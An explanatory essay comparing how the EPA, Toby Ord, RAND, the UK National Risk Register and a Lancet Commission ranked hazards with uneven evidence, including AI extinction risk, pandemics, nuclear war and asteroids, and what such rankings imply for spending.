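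Attention is more limited than worry. Matthew Sisco and colleagues (2023) found that during the COVID-19 pandemic, people who worried more about the virus did not worry less about climate change, but attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose. Money and political time are limited in the same way. If a parliamentary committee has ten days for hearings on AI and spends eight on extinction, it has two left for all other AI issues, however much its members care about them.

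## How institutions have ranked unlike risks

Officials who divide a budget have to rank harms, whereas survey respondents can call every harm very worrying. Governments, researchers and medical experts have all tried to rank hazards with very uneven evidence. Their results depend heavily on how they treated hazards that had no numerical estimate.

### Thirty-one problems at the EPA

In 1986 Lee Thomas, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked roughly 75 of its senior managers and experts to compare the problems the agency dealt with. Their 1987 report, *Unfinished Business*, ranked 31 problems, from smog to oil spills, separately for four kinds of harm: cancer, other illnesses, damage to ecosystems, and effects on welfare such as hazy views and corroded buildings.

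The staff kept the four lists separate because merging them would have meant deciding how many cases of cancer are as bad as a dead lake. The order differed a lot between lists. Indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, ranked near the top for cancer. Global warming ranked high for ecosystems and welfare but not for health.

The staff relied heavily on numbers only for the cancer list, and even those numbers were rough. For the other harms, they relied mostly on judgement. Their 31 problems included the release of genetically engineered organisms, which had almost no record of harm.

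The staff found that their rankings did not match what the agency was doing. The agency put a lot of effort into hazardous waste sites and leaking underground tanks, which the staff had ranked medium or low, and did little about radon or global warming. Its priorities were closer to how the public ranked the risks in opinion polls, partly because Congress had responded to public concern by passing laws on waste.

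The ranking can't show that the public had its priorities wrong, though people often cite it as proof. The staff judged the risk that remained after existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the agency was already spending a lot on it. They also didn't consider how much each risk would cost to reduce, or whether the people exposed to it had consented.

In 1990 the EPA's outside scientific advisers reviewed the exercise and urged the agency to focus on the best opportunities for reducing risk. More than 20 states produced their own rankings. But Congress still controlled most of the EPA's work through separate laws on air, water and waste, which limited how much money the agency could move in response to a staff ranking.

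### Toby Ord's table

The EPA's staff kept four scales, while Toby Ord used just one in *The Precipice*. He estimated the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years. These are the main entries:

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
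| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in a million |
| All causes, including others | 1 in 6 |

These hazards can be ranked on a single scale because every outcome being compared would destroy most of humanity's future prospects. If those losses are about equally bad, ranking the hazards by probability gives the same order as ranking them by expected loss.

Ord presented the figures as his own credences. For slow disasters such as climate change, he counted the chance of passing a point of no return within the century, even if the worst effects came later. The figures take into account how he expects people to respond to the dangers, so he would put the risk higher if nobody responded. He asked readers to treat them as order-of-magnitude estimates, since each could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three.

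For AI, he started from the common view among researchers that it had about an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. His 1 in 10 estimate therefore implies a one-in-five chance of existential catastrophe if such AI arrives (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1).

His margin of error is wide enough to reverse the top two risks, since AI could be as low as 1 in 30 and engineered pandemics as high as 1 in 10. Nuclear war would still rank below both, because three times 1 in 1,000 is only 0.3%.

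Other careful people disagree with Ord by much more than a factor of three. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at about 1/26 of his figure, and from engineered pathogens at about 1/330. Ord's figures cover existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, but that difference is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that Ord gave far too little evidence for his estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pathogens. Researchers in this field often keep possible methods of attack private, for good reason, but this prevents outsiders from checking the estimate.

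The table also lists risks estimated from counts of past events in the same column as risks estimated by judgment. Ord explained the difference in the text, but people tend to copy tables without the text around them.

The table has no official standing, but donors and researchers still refer to it often. When Ord returned to the subject in 2024, he thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, though he did not publish a new table.

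### A claim to priority without a number

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ..." Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Because the statement gave no probability, people with very different estimates could sign it. They could also disagree about whether AI deserved more or less attention than nuclear war.

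For the same reason, the statement doesn't help a minister decide how to divide £100 million between pandemics and AI. It was an argument for adding AI to the list of things governments worry about, and governments soon added it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in a speech that September, and Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November. Governments might have added AI anyway, since ChatGPT had already made it a political subject.

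### RAND declines to give a probability

The US government had by then asked for a formal assessment. In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, with support from both parties, as Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, notes. The law required officials to have six hazards assessed, with estimates of their likelihood where this was "reasonably feasible and credible". RAND did the work for the Department of Homeland Security, and Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, gave figures for some hazards but not others. (Anu Narayanan of RAND is not the Narayanan who criticised the use of AI forecasts in policy.)

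| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 30 m wide: about once a century. 300 m: once in 100,000 years. 3 km: once in 10 million years | Record of past impacts, and telescope observations |
| Supervolcanoes | About once in 15,000 years | Clear traces of past eruptions, poor knowledge of their global effects |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades |
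| Nuclear war | Other people's estimates for this century, from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
| Pandemics | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, very little for engineered ones |
| AI | No figure | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not building the assessment around probabilities. They would have had little confidence in any probability for new or poorly understood hazards, even one from a careful survey of experts. They also thought the six hazards arose in such different ways that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal."

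Instead, they asked the same questions about every hazard: how it could unfold, what harm it would do, how good the evidence was, and what people could do about it. They looked for four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of society, and loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. They based this choice partly on research into how the public perceives risk. Baruch Fischhoff, who helped start that research in the 1970s, was one of the report's reviewers.

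Willis and colleagues then charted the hazards by how much of the world would suffer and how good the evidence was. They rated the potential harm as global for both large asteroids and advanced AI that does not do what people want, but rated the evidence as good for asteroids and poor for AI. They recommended plans for hazards with adequate evidence and more research on those without it.

This is a reasonable way to organise the work, but it still favours hazards that are better understood. If two hazards have the same expected loss, the better understood one gets a plan while the other is only studied. That makes sense if researchers can resolve the uncertainty before the danger arrives. With AI they may not, and Willis and colleagues also advised governments to adapt their strategies to uncertainties that nobody can resolve.

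Willis and colleagues also judged how likely an AI catastrophe was, writing that there was "no compelling evidence" that AI could take over within the next 30 years. Readers can't tell whether that means a 5% chance or one in a million. Willis and colleagues listed the risk from AI as increasing over the next decade, but wrote elsewhere that they could not determine the change with any confidence.

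The figures institutions gave were mostly for the probability of events, not for death tolls. RAND's rate of one supervolcanic eruption every 15,000 years amounts to about a 0.7% chance per century. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a supervolcano at 0.01% per century, which at the same eruption rate means that about one eruption in 67 would cause one. Comparing RAND's 0.7% for an eruption with Ord's 0.1% for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war would therefore rank the two hazards in the wrong order.

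### The British grid

The UK Government scores 95 risks and scenarios in its *National Risk Register 2026*, published in July 2026 as the public version of an internal security assessment. For each one, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst version that is still plausible, and have outside experts challenge it. They then place the scenario on a grid.

The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes five likelihood bands: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. These cover the next two years for malicious acts, because such threats change quickly, and the next five years for everything else. Impact runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) and depends on the most severe effects across seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and security. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores 5 for impact and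 falls in the 5% to 25% likelihood band.

The grid suits emergency planners, who need to compare floods with power cuts, but it would be little use for ranking threats of extinction. If the AI experts' 3% chance of extinction by 2100 were spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, it would come to just under 0.2% in any five years. The superforecasters' 0.38% would come to about 0.02%. These figures differ by a factor of eight, but both belong in the lowest band, which also covers anything less likely.

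The impact scale has a similar limit. In the 2023 edition, more than 1,000 deaths in Britain were enough for the top score, "catastrophic". A national power outage received that score, and extinction could score no higher. A nuclear miscalculation between other countries scored one level lower than the power outage, because officials judged the direct effect on Britain and its interests.

The UK government treats AI as a chronic risk rather than giving it its own place on the grid. Chronic risks are long-term problems that gradually erode security, the economy or people's way of life. The government's *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 of them using a separate method, and lists AI under technology, alongside the dominance of global technology companies. Officials who assess sudden emergencies must also consider how AI could make them worse, for example by making cyber attacks faster and easier.

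In February 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Parallel Parliament records that the minister, Dan Jarvis, did not promise this but said that AI was already treated as a chronic risk and that the government's technology department had a separate register of AI risks. The register's July edition kept this arrangement.

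Classifying AI as a chronic risk makes sense for its gradual effects on jobs or public trust, but a loss of control could happen in days, which would make it the kind of emergency the grid is meant to cover. Even if nobody can yet write a worst-case scenario for it that experts would agree on, officials could publish one without scores, as they do for some wars. Professional Security noted that an earlier edition described attacks on Britain and its partners without giving their likelihood or impact. Officials probably left out those scores for secrecy, not because they couldn't estimate them.

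### The Lancet Commission's two tiers

In October 2026 a commission set up by *The Lancet*, a medical journal, tried to rank measured and unmeasured hazards together. Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs a health statistics institute in Seattle, led the three-year project. They presented 17 threats at a summit in Berlin.

According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the commission defined threats as the largest causes of future health loss that policy could change, including social conditions as well as diseases. It measured them in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each threat, the commission modelled a plausible best future and a plausible worst one from 2025 to 2100, and the score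 was the difference in DALYs between them. For example, if smoking caused 10 billion DALYs in the worst future and 4 billion in the best, its score would be 6 billion.

Fifteen threats scored more than 1 billion DALYs, about twice the toll of COVID-19. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) lists them: air pollution, antimicrobial resistance, childhood malnutrition, climate change, the collapse of international health aid, conventional war, heavy drinking, high blood pressure, income inequality, low education, natural pandemics, obesity, poor mental health, smoking and unhealthy ageing. Obesity came first, with 23.1 billion DALYs, or about 46 times the toll of COVID-19. Low education and income inequality came next.

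These scores can't be added up, because the commission calculated each one separately and the threats overlap. If a poor man left school early, smokes and has high blood pressure, the same lost years of his life could be counted under all four threats.

The commission put two threats in a higher tier because they could cause human extinction by 2100: nuclear war followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons. The commission had no record from which to model extinction, so it relied on expert opinion and forecasts. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traces the commission's figures for AI to the 2022 tournament, where the superforecasters gave 0.4%, after rounding, and the AI experts gave 3%.

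### Obesity and extinction on one scale

Kanem said at the launch that all 17 threats ran to billions of DALYs. A rough calculation for AI agrees. Suppose extinction would cost each of the eight billion people alive 40 years of healthy life:

Superforecasters: 0.4% × 8 billion × 40 ≈ 1.3 billion DALYs  
AI experts: 3% × 8 billion × 40 ≈ 9.6 billion DALYs

The superforecasters gave a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people, which works out to at least about 1.3 billion DALYs (4% × 800 million × 40). Both hazards therefore pass the commission's threshold, but on these figures AI would rank well below obesity.

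That comparison is unfair to AI, however, because the obesity figure is the whole gap between a good future and a bad one, without adjusting for how unlikely the bad one is. If extinction counted as AI's plausible worst future, the gap would be 320 billion DALYs, nearly 14 times the obesity figure and more than the 246 billion that the commission forecast for all disease and injury up to 2100. So AI could rank below obesity or far above it, depending on whether someone multiplies the harm by its probability or asks only whether extinction is plausible.

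DALYs also leave out most of what people find uniquely bad about extinction, because they count only the years that people lose and so exclude people who are never born. A smaller population has less illness to count, and after extinction the burden of disease would be zero. For the same reason, according to Dockrill, the commission expected better education to reduce the burden of disease partly by slowing population growth.

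A separate tier is a sensible response to both problems, as long as readers understand that it expresses a value judgement. The commission decided that a small chance of losing everyone deserved special attention. It could not have derived this from its scale, and someone who cares only about people alive today could reasonably put obesity first.

### What the commission left out

The commission agreed that asteroids and supervolcanoes could in theory cause extinction, but excluded them as too unlikely to matter before 2100. The superforecasters' estimate fits this decision. They gave a 0.0043% chance of extinction from all natural causes except disease, which comes to about 14 million DALYs on the same assumptions, roughly a seventieth of the threshold.

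The Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025) describes an assessment in which other researchers chose five threats, including asteroids. They included AI only in military decisions. The researchers were warning that countries need to cooperate, and asteroid defence is a good example of a problem that countries can solve together.

The commission also left out mirror life, but in this case because it thought it was too early to quantify the danger. Ordinary living things use molecules that come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and they consistently use one form of each. Nobody has yet built bacteria from the opposite forms, but it may be possible. In 2024 a group of 38 researchers warned that such mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread without natural enemies.

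The reason for excluding mirror life seems to apply to AI too. The AI systems that people fear could cause extinction don't exist yet either, and the commission had no model of how they would do it. CSIS's summary of an interview with Murray, *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, calls malicious AI a "wildcard". The clearest difference is that the tournament's organisers had asked people about AI in 2022 and received a numerical estimate. If they had also asked about mirror bacteria, the commission would have had an estimate for those too, based on the same sort of guesswork.

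The commission could reasonably answer that AI is more urgent because people already misuse it, whereas mirror bacteria are probably at least a decade away. But the best time to prevent mirror life may be before anyone makes it, while only a few laboratories could try. Leaving a hazard off a list because it has no number has the same effect as setting its risk to zero, even if nobody intends that.

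The AI forecasts were old, and a larger panel had made newer forecasts of AI catastrophe earlier in 2026. The older forecasts also covered extinction caused by AI in general, including through accidents or loss of control, so they don't fit well in a category that Kanem described as malicious use. Anderson points out that Evan Hubinger's personal estimate, more than 10% within a decade, is over three times the AI experts' estimate for the whole century.

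Kanem described both extinction threats as carrying a "non-zero risk", which is also true of asteroids. In *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, Cribb (2026) went further, calling the report the first international scientific study to project the likelihood of human extinction this century "based on current data", but the AI figures were judgements from four years earlier. Cribb also reports that the commission saw climate change as an extinction risk in later centuries, so the cut-off at 2100 helped keep climate change in the lower tier.

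The commission called for better-prepared health systems, much more investment in new technology, and a permanent monitor to update the list. It is too soon to tell whether governments will agree. Such a monitor could at least replace the 2022 forecasts and add mirror life if the evidence changes.

### What people actually spend

Governments and donors do not follow any of these rankings very closely. For 2024, NASA requested about $250 million for planetary defence, most of it for the NEO Surveyor telescope. The US government spends about $2.5 billion a year on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and materials.

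Nobody has a reliable total for spending on AI safety. Charities and governments spent an estimated $100 million or so on preventing an AI catastrophe in 2023, and they probably spend much more now. Companies do not publish comparable figures for their own safety work.

The table compares these sums with the deaths that forecasters expect from extinction alone, spread evenly over the period. The asteroid estimate is Ord's, and the other two are the superforecasters' medians.

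| Hazard | Spending per year | Expected deaths per year | Spending per expected death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | $250 million | 80 | $3.1 million |
| Nuclear war | $2.5 billion | 76,000 | $33,000 |
| AI | $100 million | 390,000 | $260 |

Spending on AI looks about 12,000 times too low compared with spending on asteroids, but several things could shrink the gap. Asteroid surveys also protect cities from smaller impacts, a benefit the table leaves out. Counting nuclear wars with survivors would cut the nuclear figure to about $6,000 or less. If companies' work brought the AI total to $10 billion, the AI figure would rise to $26,000, close to the table's figure for nuclear war.

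It is also hard to decide what counts as reducing a risk. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimated that nuclear-armed countries spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024. Supporters of deterrence would count that as spending to prevent war, while the campaign sees it as funding the danger. Some work at AI companies is hard to classify for the same reason, because training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways and also easier to sell.

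The table doesn't show what an extra dollar would achieve, either. Astronomers know how to find asteroids, whereas much of the money for AI safety pays for research that may not work. Still, if the superforecasters' estimate is roughly right, an extra dollar for AI safety could do as much good as one for finding asteroids, even if it were thousands of times less likely to succeed.

### Ranking hazards one by one

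In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to ranking separate hazards. They argue that a disaster depends on how vulnerable people are and how they respond, as well as on the event that starts it, and that one crisis can set off another. A drought that a stable country could survive might bring down a weak government and start a war. A list of separate causes would miss much of that danger and probably underrate climate change most of all.

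RAND's team gave a similar example. Countries would find it harder to deflect an asteroid if a pandemic or a nuclear war had already broken down cooperation between them. Willis and colleagues also saw AI mainly as making other hazards worse.

Ord recognised the problem in his book, where he guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to go to war with each other. A tenth of his total of 1 in 6 is about 1.7%, or 17 times his figure for nuclear war. But his table has no line for war between great powers, because it does most of its damage by making other hazards more likely, such as a reckless race to build AI.

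A planner dividing money among hazards can account for links between them by asking how much the total risk would fall if one hazard disappeared. Suppose climate change has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe directly, war has a 1% chance for unrelated reasons, and warming adds 0.5 percentage points by making war more likely. The total risk is 1.6%.

Without climate change: the risk falls by 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 percentage points  
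Without war: the risk falls by 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 percentage points

Climate change now counts for six times its direct risk, though war still ranks first. The two reductions add up to 2.1 points, more than the total risk, because both include the 0.5%. This double counting is harmless if the planner uses the figures only to compare hazards and never adds them up. The Lancet Commission's scores should also be compared and not added.

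Estimating all these links is much harder than listing the threats. The commission's 17 threats form 136 pairs, and for most pairs nobody has a record or a model of how one threat affects the other. Following Cremer and Kemp's advice would therefore mean relying even more on judgement. But they are right that leaving out a link amounts to assuming that neither threat affects the other, so a planner should at least estimate the few links that could change the ranking.

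Cremer and Kemp also object that a small and unusual group of researchers decided which outcomes are worst, and they want far more people to have a say. Their objection is strongest where a ranking depends on values. Citizens can decide as well as any commission whether extinction deserves its own tier, or whether concerns about consent should raise a waste dump's ranking. They would still need specialists and forecasters to help them judge how likely each disaster is.
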